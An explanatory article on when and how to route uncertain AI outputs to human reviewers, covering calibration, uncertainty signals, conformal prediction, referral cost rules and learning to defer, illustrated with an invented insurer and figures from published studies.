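# Human review of ambiguous AI outputs and reviewer qualifications

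## What human review of AI outputs involves

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system produced and confirms, changes or rejects it. Insurers use it for claims, welfare agencies for benefit payments, hospitals for medical images, online platforms for posts, and software teams for the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Checking everything is usually too expensive, so many organisations let the system settle the cases it handles well and send the doubtful ones to a human reviewer. Sending a case to a reviewer instead of acting on the output is called a referral, and the share of cases the system decides without one is called its coverage.

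Coverage, the share of cases a system decides without a person, varies a lot, even inside one company. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the insurer processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, and staff took the claims on which the system was uncertain. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, software does nearly all the work on spoiled-food claims in Australia, but coverage is zero because a person makes every payment decision.

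### An invented insurer

An invented example with specific numbers makes the trade-offs easier to see. An insurer receives 10,000 claims a week and runs each one through an AI system. The system recommends paying or refusing the claim and attaches a confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that the recommendation is right.

| Confidence band | Claims a week | Right | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
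| High | 7,000 | 99% | 70 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 90% | 200 |
| Low | 1,000 | 70% | 300 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 94.3% | 570 |

A wrong decision costs $200, so without review the 570 errors a week cost $114,000. A review takes 10 minutes and costs $12. A reviewer working alone is right 92% of the time.

Reviewers working alone are right 92% of the time. If they decided all 10,000 claims, they would make 800 errors, 230 more than the system makes, and the work would cost $120,000 and take nearly 1,700 hours. But more than half of the system's errors are in the low band, which contains only a tenth of the claims. The system is right on 70% of those claims, so a reviewer who is right on 92% would be a large improvement.

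### One claim, from output to record

A customer files an insurance claim for a laptop ruined by a burst pipe and uploads a photograph and a repair invoice. The insurer's AI system compares the invoice with the policy and recommends refusal because the invoice seems to predate the leak. Its confidence is 70%, which is below the insurer's threshold, so the claim goes into a human reviewer's queue.

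By this point two organisations have shaped the outcome. The provider built the system. The insurer, as the deployer (the organisation using the system for its own decisions), chose the threshold, wrote the claims rules and hired the reviewers.

The reviewer checks the photograph, the invoice and the customer's statement directly, rather than relying on the system's output about them. The system has misread a smudged 7 on the invoice as a 1. The reviewer overrides the refusal by approving payment, and records the decision and the reason. The payments team then pays the customer. Later, an analyst reviewing the records finds a series of misread dates and reports it to the provider. If the reviewer had upheld the refusal, the customer could have appealed, ideally to a different person.

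The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published an example of such a chain for advances, money that benefit claimants can request before their first regular payment. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a model scores each request for fraud risk and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. Claimants can appeal, as with any payment decision. DWP adds randomly chosen control cases to the queue, and the employee is not shown the risk rating or told that the model made the referral. The model refers requests because of high fraud risk rather than low confidence. DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions but also mentions requests that go through automatically, so employees presumably decide only the referred ones.

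In Project Nemo, Allianz's claims process in Australia, seven AI agents work on each claim. One plans the work, others handle data security, coverage, the weather on the day, fraud and the payout amount, and the last summarizes the other agents' decisions. A person then uses that summary to make the payment decision. Claims reach this final review less than five minutes after filing.

### Why an output is ambiguous

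Whether a reviewer can help with a referred case depends on why it is doubtful. The model may lack knowledge, the evidence may be missing or noisy, the rule may be vague, or informed people may disagree about values.

Lack of knowledge is the case a better model can fix. Suppose the insurer starts covering heat pumps, but its system's training data included no heat pump claims. This is usually called epistemic uncertainty, and the usual remedy is more training data from the unfamiliar area (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, *Position*, 2025).

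Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved with a very small example that more data of the same kind can leave uncertainty unchanged. All the training data come from one setting, where the answers are coin flips. The answer in a second setting depends on a hidden fact that the first setting gives no information about. Unlimited data from the first setting therefore don't reduce the uncertainty about the second, but one observation from the second removes it. An insurer can easily get into this position by paying every claim under $100 without inspection. Its files will hold thousands of small claims but no findings on whether any were honest. More of these files won't help a model detect fraud in small claims, but inspecting some of the claims would.

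The smudge could have made the date on the invoice impossible for anyone to read. Kirchhof and colleagues describe uncertainty from noisy or incomplete data, called aleatoric uncertainty, as a risk of error that remains however good the model is. Better evidence helps, such as a clean copy from the repair shop. A reviewer therefore has an advantage over the system if they can phone the shop, but is guessing too if they have only the same smudged page. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) cautions against treating the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty as absolute, since a change of context, such as the phone call, can turn one into the other.

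Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measured how much extra context helps human judges. They asked people to rate the toxicity of online comments and the similarity of word pairs, and scored each person's uncertainty (ambiguity) separately from disagreement between people. Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, extra context reduced the ambiguity score by 25.7% for comments and 21.4% for word pairs.

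When a rule is vague, a reviewer can have all the facts and still be unsure of the answer. For example, an insurance policy might cover "sudden" water damage, and the claim might involve a pipe that dripped for three days before the ceiling fell in. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading AI models the then-current version of OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour and asked whether particular answers complied. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the principles. A better model could learn how the insurer's senior staff interpret "sudden" if they interpret it consistently, but if they don't, somebody has to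 rewrite the rule.

In other cases the facts are plain, but the rule leaves room for discretion and people disagree. Suppose a bereaved customer files a claim two weeks after the deadline. One reviewer might put compassion first and another equal treatment of all policyholders, and neither would be mistaken. Such cases are common in content moderation. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested a low-cost moderation model on 142,658 comments that people had already rated. The model gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic, though only 30% of the human raters had called it toxic. Yadav points out that contested items may have no objective truth, so sending one to a human transfers the authority to decide but doesn't necessarily produce a right answer. A better model might predict how raters will split, but it can't remove their disagreement.

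In practice, disagreement can have several causes at once, and on its own it is weak evidence of a clash of values. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on people who label text, trace disagreement to the data, the task and the labellers. They cite one study in which labellers' moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did, and another in which labellers gave inconsistent responses around a quarter of the time, which looks more like noise than principle. Misjudging the cause can make disagreement worse. When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, whatever the source of the uncertainty, disagreement rose by 3.54% for comments and 2.06% for word pairs.

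### Error types and base rates

The insurer's 570 errors are either false positives, where it refuses a valid claim, or false negatives, where it pays an invalid one. The flat $200 does not reflect that the customer bears the first kind of error and the insurer bears the second. In moderation, as Yadav describes it, a false negative lets harm spread and a false positive is censorship, and how to weigh them is a contested value judgment.

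The share of a system's alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of all cases in which the thing it looks for is present. When that thing is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, because there are so many harmless cases it could wrongly flag.

DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that scans around 2 million messages a month from benefit claimants and flags those that may indicate a risk of harm. In 2024 it caught 79.7% of the urgent messages (its recall), but only 15.3% of the messages it flagged were urgent (its precision). DWP says low precision is expected when the outcome is so rare. It doesn't give the true share of urgent messages, but about 1% of the messages used to build the model were labelled urgent. If the share in real traffic is also 1%, claimants send about 20,000 urgent messages a month. The model would flag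 roughly 16,000 of these and miss 4,000. It would also flag some 88,000 non-urgent messages, which is under 5% of all the non-urgent ones. If a fifth of the messages were urgent and the error rates stayed the same, about 82% of the flags would be correct.

So most flags can be false even if the model is good. The 1% may well be too low, because staff had labelled only messages containing particular keywords, and some urgent messages therefore went into the data as non-urgent.

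### When the review happens

The laptop claim reached a person before the insurer acted on it. Review before a decision takes effect can prevent the harm altogether, but it delays the decision. DWP reports that the median delay for advances that the model marked as high-risk and an employee then approved was one day longer than for automatic approvals.

Review on appeal starts when the person affected challenges a decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge what platforms do to their posts and accounts, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. That figure isn't an error rate for all decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case, and nobody appeals a mistake in their own favour,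 such as an insurance claim paid in error.

Reviewing a random sample covers that gap. Seventy of the insurer's errors are in the high-confidence band, where referral by low confidence never sends claims for review. A random sample of 200 claims from that band would turn up about two of them, enough to show that they exist. DWP used its control cases in a related way, comparing them with the model's referrals to estimate that the model was around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

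People who supervise a running system review the whole flow of outputs. Allianz managers use dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes to spot deviations early. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) name three practices for overseeing AI agents, which are post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering.

### A necessary step or a power to intervene

People in the field call many of these arrangements "human in the loop", which blurs an important difference. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a taxonomy based on what would happen without the person. Human involvement is constitutive, and the person is a gate, when the process can't produce an effective decision without a human contribution. It is corrective, and the person is a switch, when the process reaches a decision by default but a person can prevent, change or override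 it. If the reviewer goes home early, a claim that needs sign-off waits, while a claim with a veto window goes through. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate, however routine it has become.

Baum and Laux divide corrective involvement by timing. In the synchronous form, a person can intervene before an individual decision takes effect, as when a manager watches the payment queue and can halt it. In the asynchronous form, a person reviews past operation and changes how the system behaves in future, which is the purpose of the insurer's random samples. In the anticipatory form, a person sets limits in advance and revises them in light of the results, as with the insurer's threshold. Appeals fit less well because they come after the decision has taken effect, as asynchronous review does, but change that same decision.

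People can shift from approving each step of an AI's work to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder reported Anthropic's data on Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each step. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps to around 9%. Anthropic interprets both increases as signs of this shift among experienced users.

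Neither position guarantees that anyone is really checking. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for a corrective role whose holder is prepared and able to monitor and intervene, and they argue that a person who approves everything by reflex is not overseeing anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of a system that people reviewed periodically, adopts the same view. A conscientious reviewer at a gate does stop errors but is also part of the process, and Baum and Laux worry that someone who helps run a process loses the distance needed to judge it. Where there is no alternative, they allow one person to hold both roles, with an independent person checking at another level. Their worry is a reason for the insurer to give the random samples to someone who doesn't also clear the referral queue.

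## Detecting which outputs are uncertain

An organisation can send its AI system's doubtful outputs to human reviewers only if it can identify them. Most organisations start with the system's own confidence, because it is available for every output with little extra computation. But confidence is often too high, and some kinds of error barely lower it, so the organisation has to correct it first and then add other triggers for review.

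### From raw score to confidence

A classifier is a model that picks one answer from a fixed list. It computes a raw score for each possible answer, and the softmax function converts these scores into percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For the laptop claim, the insurer's model computed raw scores of 2.1 for refusal and 0.4 for payment, which softmax converts to 85% and 15%.

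The 85% can overstate the chance that refusal is right, even though the figures add up to 100%. Training pushes the percentage for the known answer towards 100%, so a model can give percentages as extreme on new claims as on the examples it has seen, even though it makes more mistakes on new claims. The insurer checked past claims that had scored like the laptop's and found that the system had been right on only 70% of them, so the laptop claim entered the queue with a confidence of 70%.

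### Calibration and how to measure it

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of its outputs at 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the outputs into confidence bands, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share that was right, and average the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the outputs:

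ECE = sum over bands of (outputs in band ÷ all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

The insurer's raw scores, before any correction, give this result:

| Band | Share of claims | Average raw confidence | Right | Gap (points) | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99.99% | 99% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 20% | 99% | 90% | 9 | 1.8 |
| Low | 10% | 85% | 70% | 15 | 1.5 |
| All claims | 100% | | 94.3% | | 4.0 |

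The ECE is only 4 percentage points (0.04) because most claims are easy. On the claims where referral matters most, the raw confidence is 15 points too high.

ECE also changes with the choice of bands, and it can be perfect even when the confidence scores don't help reviewers choose what to check. If the insurer's system gave every claim a confidence of 94.3%, its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell which claims to refer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) therefore distinguishes calibration from ranking, which is measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The insurer's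 three bands have an AUROC of 0.84.

### Recalibration on held-out cases

Recalibration corrects the percentages using cases with known answers that were not used in training. In temperature scaling, a common method, the deployer divides all raw scores by one number, the temperature, chosen so that the resulting percentages best fit these held-out cases. The insurer's temperature is 2, so the laptop's scores become 1.05 and 0.2, which softmax converts to 70% and 30%. Average confidence in the three bands falls to about 99%, 91% and 70%, close to the true rates. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) sets aside 20% of its data to fit a temperature in this way.

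Recalibrating the scores, for example by halving them all, leaves the claims in the same order, so it won't help the insurer find its 1,000 most doubtful claims. It does matter when the insurer compares the system's confidence with another figure, such as a reviewer's accuracy. At a raw confidence of 99%, the system appears more accurate than a reviewer who is right 92% of the time, but not once that confidence is recalibrated to 91%.

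The held-out cases have to resemble the full mix of claims. If the insurer uses only claims that reviewers have already seen, it learns only about the doubtful ones. One temperature also may not suit every type of claim. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 100 medical exam questions from each of 20 specialties. Averaged over the models, ECE ranged from 0.041 in the best specialty to 0.141 in the worst, social and preventive medicine. With so few questions per specialty, some of that spread is chance, but a threefold difference is a good reason to check each large claim type separately.

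### Token probabilities

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it can word the same answer in many ways. This makes its confidence in an answer harder to define, so researchers have tried several signals.

The most direct measure of uncertainty is the probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If an insurer asks the model for one word, "pay" or "refuse", the insurer can read off the probability of that word. For a longer answer, the insurer multiplies the probabilities of all n tokens and takes the nth root, because long answers would otherwise always look doubtful. For example, three tokens at 90%, 80% and 90% multiply to 64.8%, and the cube root of that is 86.5%.

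*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the probability a model gives its answer letter predicts whether the answer is right, using nine models available in 2024 and 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. The AUROC of this probability ranged from 0.71 for the weakest model to 0.87 for GPT-4o, the most accurate. GPT-4o was right on 98% of questions when the probability was above the cut-off that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and on 66% when it was below.

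Token probabilities are a better signal of uncertainty in multiple-choice answers than in free text. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes how a model writing free text may split its probability between "the pipe burst" and "a burst pipe", and so seem unsure of the answer when only the wording is uncertain. Providers also don't always release token probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini.

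### Confidence stated in words

Any model can state its confidence from 0 to 100 if the prompt asks for it, but in the medical exam test these scores were close to useless. The median stated confidence was between 90 and 100 for every model, and the AUROC ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7.

A much stronger model did better at ranking but very badly at calibration. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each. They dropped 13, mostly because somebody had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model's average stated probability on the other 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only 9 (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513 and the AUROC 0.714. The 17 conjectures rated at 75% or more included 4 of the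 9 successes. There were only nine successes, and predicting whether one can solve a problem is harder than judging a finished answer. Even so, the stated probabilities were useful for deciding which problems to try first, although they were far too high.

A model's confidence also depends on how the prompt presents the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) treats this as a basic cause of miscalibration that a deployer can reduce without retraining the model.

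### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A deployer can estimate uncertainty by asking the question several times and measuring how much the answers agree. Comparing the answers letter by letter would count "17 March" and "March 17th" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning.

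Suppose the insurer asks its model ten times for the date on the smudged invoice. A second, smaller model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Six answers mean 11 March, three mean 17 March and one is that the date is illegible, so the groups' shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is minus the sum of each share times its natural logarithm, which is 0.90 here. It ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to 2.30, when all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by that maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 for the invoice.

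Disagreement between a model's reasoning paths is a good reason to refer a case for human review. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) compared several reasoning paths from each of five models on three benchmarks. Error rates were typically 40% to 70% when the paths disagreed and generally below 15% when they were unanimous.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a weak reason to skip human review. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The true error rate may be lower because some of the questions looked ambiguous or mislabelled. Some of the agreement also arose because GPT-4.1 and its smaller version both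 tended to avoid option D, regardless of its content.

Generating repeated answers also takes more computation, which may not be worthwhile for short factual answers. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) compared signals on three small open models, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets. Agreement in meaning among ten extra answers had an average AUROC of 0.793, and the model's stated confidence had 0.700. The best signal, at 0.820, was how strongly the model's probability concentrated on a single choice for the first meaningful token, which can be measured from one answer.

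### Disagreement among several models

A model that has learned something wrong may repeat it every time, but a different model may not have learned the same error. The simplest check is to ask a second model the same question and see whether the answers match. Cross-model perplexity takes less compute, because the second model only processes the first model's answer and computes how improbable each token is.

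Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested both on pairs of open models with at most 8 billion parameters, alongside semantic entropy from ten answers by the first model. These are the average AUROCs:

| Signal | Multiple choice | Trivia with source text | Trivia without | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's answer matches | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
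| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Checking answers with a second model helped most in school maths, where two models are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by accident. It fails when both models have the same gap in knowledge. For one pair with almost equal accuracy on trivia, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity fell to 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

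Such shared gaps are common, even between models from different companies. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of the science questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* also found that different model families made identical errors on the hardest questions.

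*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes combining both checks, because differences between one model's repeated answers reveal ambiguity in the question, and disagreement between models reveals gaps in a model's knowledge. A sensible order for the insurer is to use token probabilities if the provider releases them, repeat the question when the answer is free text, and pay for a second model from another developer where mistakes are expensive.

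### What training and newer models have done to calibration

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, can be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found this by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. But in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), every base model had an expected calibration error above 0.3 on mathematics benchmarks.

The training that turns a base model into an assistant usually makes calibration worse, even as accuracy improves. One cause is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model does better by guessing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, seems especially likely to worsen calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning raised accuracy more than training on worked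 examples did, but it left models overconfident. Training on worked examples produced much better calibration.

Larger and newer models have nevertheless done better on many tests. In the medical study by Boie and colleagues, ECE was 0.127 for GPT-4o and 0.063 for GPT-5. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Random guessing at 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst was the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. A newer version can therefore do worse than an older one, particularly if it is small and cheap.

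The difficulty of the questions affects calibration at least as much as the model does. Strong models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 on exam questions and 0.51 on open conjectures, but the conjectures were at the limit of what the model could do. Training aimed at calibration can help. One such method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cut ECE for repeated answers from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones.

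A deployer can't rely on the provider for these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine widely used models and found no calibration results. The insurer has to measure calibration on its own claims, and again whenever the provider changes the model.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the deployer chooses in advance. Suppose the insurer wants the set to contain the right answer for 97% of claims. It takes 999 past claims that have known right answers and were not in the training data. For each claim, it records the confidence the system gave to the right answer, whether or not the system recommended that answer. It ranks these figures and takes the 30th lowest, say 20%, as the cut-off. For a new claim, the set contains every answer with a confidence of at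 least 20%.

The guarantee follows because, if the new claim comes from the same mix as the old ones, its figure is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Thirty of those places are below the cut-off, so the set misses the right answer 3% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the confidence is badly calibrated, though a poor score produces more sets with several answers.

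The system can then refer a claim to a reviewer when its set contains more than one answer. The laptop claim, at 70% for refusal and 30% for payment, has both answers in its set and goes to a reviewer. A claim at 95% and 5% has only one, so the system decides it. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses this rule for images and chooses the expert based on the contents of the set. An insurer could likewise send a claim that might be for a flood or a burst pipe to someone who knows water damage.

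The guarantee assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A flood, a new product or a new type of fraud breaks that assumption. The hit rate is also an average over all claims, so it can be much lower for one type, and it doesn't apply separately to the claims the system decides. When there are only two possible answers, a set with both always includes the right one, so every miss is a claim that went through without review. If 1,000 of the 10,000 weekly claims get both answers, the 300 misses all fall among the other 9,000, an error rate of 3.3%.

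### What confidence misses

Some errors come with high confidence, so a confidence threshold will miss them. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions to answer from a folder of financial documents that also held irrelevant files. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more. Sánchez later found that the scoring had rejected some right answers, and a provisional correction lowered the share to about half.

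To catch confident errors, the insurer can refer claims when a source that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as a second model, disagrees with the decision. Because these errors are rare, many of the referrals can be false alarms. Suppose a second model flags half of the 70 errors in the insurer's high band and 5% of the 6,930 right decisions. Reviewers would receive 382 claims a week, only 35 of them errors. If they are right 92% of the time, they would fix 32 errors and introduce 28 new ones. The insurer should therefore refer only strong disagreements, or ones that point to something a reviewer can check, such as two different readings of a date. Errors that both models make will still get through, and only random checks of unreferred claims can find them.

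A model that has never seen a heat pump claim may process one as a boiler claim and be just as confident, so detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a test of the input itself. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models on medical problems where familiar patterns of reasoning fail. Even the best models had low accuracy, but their repeated answers agreed enough to make them look confident. The insurer can convert each claim into a list of numbers that represents its content, measure the distance to the most similar training claims, and send claims beyond a cut-off distance to a reviewer. If the cut-off is set so that only 1% of held-out ordinary claims exceed it, about 100 ordinary claims a week would be referred along with the unfamiliar ones. A heat pump claim may still read much like a boiler claim, so it also helps to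 refer every claim on a new product.

Missing documents are a problem because a model will usually answer without them. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise diagnostic uncertainty in patient records. The best unmodified model had an accuracy of 5.7%, and special training raised the best result to 65.8%. An insurer can avoid relying on this ability by checking for the required documents before the model runs. If the repair invoice is absent or unreadable, the claim goes to someone who can request a new copy. The insurer can also require a pointer to the supporting passage for each factual statement, and refer the claim if the passage doesn't exist or doesn't support the statement. This second check is close to what Sánchez recommends.

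A model can also appear confident when a rule is vague. It may interpret "sudden" water damage the same way every time, even though the insurer's own staff disagree about what the term covers. To catch these cases, the insurer can keep a list of disputed terms, drawn from past disagreements between reviewers and from clauses that different models interpret differently. Any claim whose outcome depends on a listed term goes to a person, regardless of the model's confidence.

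## Deciding which cases go to a human reviewer

Reviewers cost money and make mistakes too, so referring a doubtful output to one is worthwhile only if the reviewer improves on the system by enough to justify the expense.

### The referral rule

Let p be the probability that the system is right about a case, h the probability that a reviewer would be right about that kind of case, C the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. If the system decides, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If a reviewer decides, it is r + (1 − h) × C. Referral is cheaper when

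h − p > r ÷ C

The left side is the gain in accuracy, and the right side is the gain needed to pay for the review.

At the insurer, a review costs $12 and an error costs $200, so a review has to raise the chance of a right decision by more than 6 percentage points. Reviewers are right 92% of the time, so a review is worthwhile only when the system is less than 86% likely to be right, which is true only in the low band. A low-band claim costs $60 in expected errors if the system decides, and $28 if a reviewer does ($12 for the review and $16 in expected errors). A middle-band claim costs $20 with the system and $28 with a reviewer, so referring it loses $8 even though the reviewer is slightly more accurate.

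If an error cost $1,000, the required gain would be 1.2 points and the threshold would rise to 90.8%. The middle band, where the system is right 90% of the time, would then go to reviewers too. The high band stays with the system at any error cost, because the system is more accurate than the reviewers there.

| Claims referred | Coverage | Error rate of the system's decisions | All errors a week | Weekly cost, $200 an error | Weekly cost, $1,000 an error |
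|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.7% | 570 | $114,000 | $570,000 |
| Low band | 90% | 3.0% | 350 | $82,000 | $362,000 |
| Low and middle bands | 70% | 1.0% | 310 | $98,000 | $346,000 |
| All | 0% | – | 800 | $280,000 | $920,000 |

This calculation assumes that reviewers are right 92% of the time, which is an average over every kind of claim. Claims that are hard for the system are often hard for people as well. If reviewers were right on only 75% of the low band, each claim there would cost the insurer $62 with referral and $60 without it. Uncertain cases are worth referring only where people do better than the system, so the insurer needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the low band itself.

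The answer can differ between two claims with the same confidence, because h depends on what the reviewer can find out, as with the smudged invoice. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) presents a method for finding cases where people use information that algorithms miss. The method groups cases that look the same to a set of prediction algorithms, then checks whether human judgments still help to separate the right answers within a group. The test used 500 chest X-rays and eight models from a public competition's leaderboard. The algorithms were competitive with expert radiologists overall, so comparing average performance would have been a poor guide to which X-rays a radiologist should read.

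### Chow's rule and selective classification

The idea of letting a machine reject uncertain cases goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition. A machine that reads printed characters can classify a blurred one or reject it and leave it to a person. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection and rejects a case when the machine's confidence is below 1 − (penalty for a rejection ÷ penalty for an error).

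For the insurer, referring a case costs $28, including the $12 fee and the reviewer's expected errors, so the threshold is 1 − 28/200, or 86%, as before. If the formula included only the fee, the threshold would be 94%, and the insurer would lose $16,000 a week by referring the middle band.

Later work on selective classification, including Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper on deep neural networks, studies the effect of moving the threshold. The standard graph shows how the error rate among the cases the system decides changes with coverage. For the insurer, that error rate is 5.7% at full coverage, 3.0% at 90% and 1.0% at 70%. If a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, its error rate falls steeply as coverage shrinks.

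The curve is useful for comparing two systems, but it doesn't show what happens to the referred cases. Lowering coverage from 90% to 70% cuts the error rate of the insurer's automatic decisions by two thirds, but it removes only 40 errors across all claims, because the reviewers make 160 errors on claims where the system would have made 200.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule compares the system's confidence with a fixed threshold, which works if reviewers are equally good at everything. But if the insurer's reviewers are excellent on water damage and poor at valuing jewellery, the system should send them an uncertain water damage claim and handle an equally uncertain jewellery claim itself. Learning to defer trains a system to predict for each case whether it or a reviewer is more likely to be right, using data on reviewers' past performance.

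Madras and colleagues proposed this approach in 2018. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag introduced what *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes as the first consistent loss function for it. A loss function is the score that a system is trained to minimise, and this one is consistent if minimising it also produces the best division of work between the system and the person.

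The method adds one more class to the list of possible answers. The insurer's model would choose between "pay", "refuse" and "defer", with a softmax percentage for each. Each training case needs the right answer and the answer that a reviewer gave. The loss for one case is

−ln(percentage on the right answer) − [1 if the reviewer was right, otherwise 0] × ln(percentage on "defer")

If the model assigns 30% to "pay", 50% to "refuse" and 20% to "defer" on a past claim that the insurer should have paid, the first term is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. If the reviewer got this claim right, the second term adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, so training raises the probabilities of both "pay" and "defer". If the reviewer got it wrong, the second term is zero and training raises only the probability of "pay".

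Over many similar claims, the percentages become proportional to how often each option is right. Suppose refusal has a 70% chance of being right for low-band claims, and reviewers are right 92% of the time. The weights are then 0.70 for "refuse", 0.30 for "pay" and 0.92 for "defer". Dividing each by their total of 1.92 gives about 36%, 16% and 48%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the claim goes to a reviewer. In general, the system defers when h, the chance that a reviewer is right, is at least as large as p, the chance that the better of the other two options is right.

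That is the referral rule for when review is free. It would send the insurer's middle band to reviewers, because they are right 92% of the time and the model 90%, and lose $8 on each claim. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule, which picks the option with the lowest expected error cost plus fees. The rule also covers whether to buy extra information for the person handling the case. Suppose a $12 reviewer is right 80% of the time on smudged invoices, and 97% of the time with a clean copy that costs $15. The expected cost is $52 without the copy and $33 with it, so the system should order the copy before the reviewer starts. A reviewer who looks like a poor choice on the original file can therefore be the best choice with the right document.

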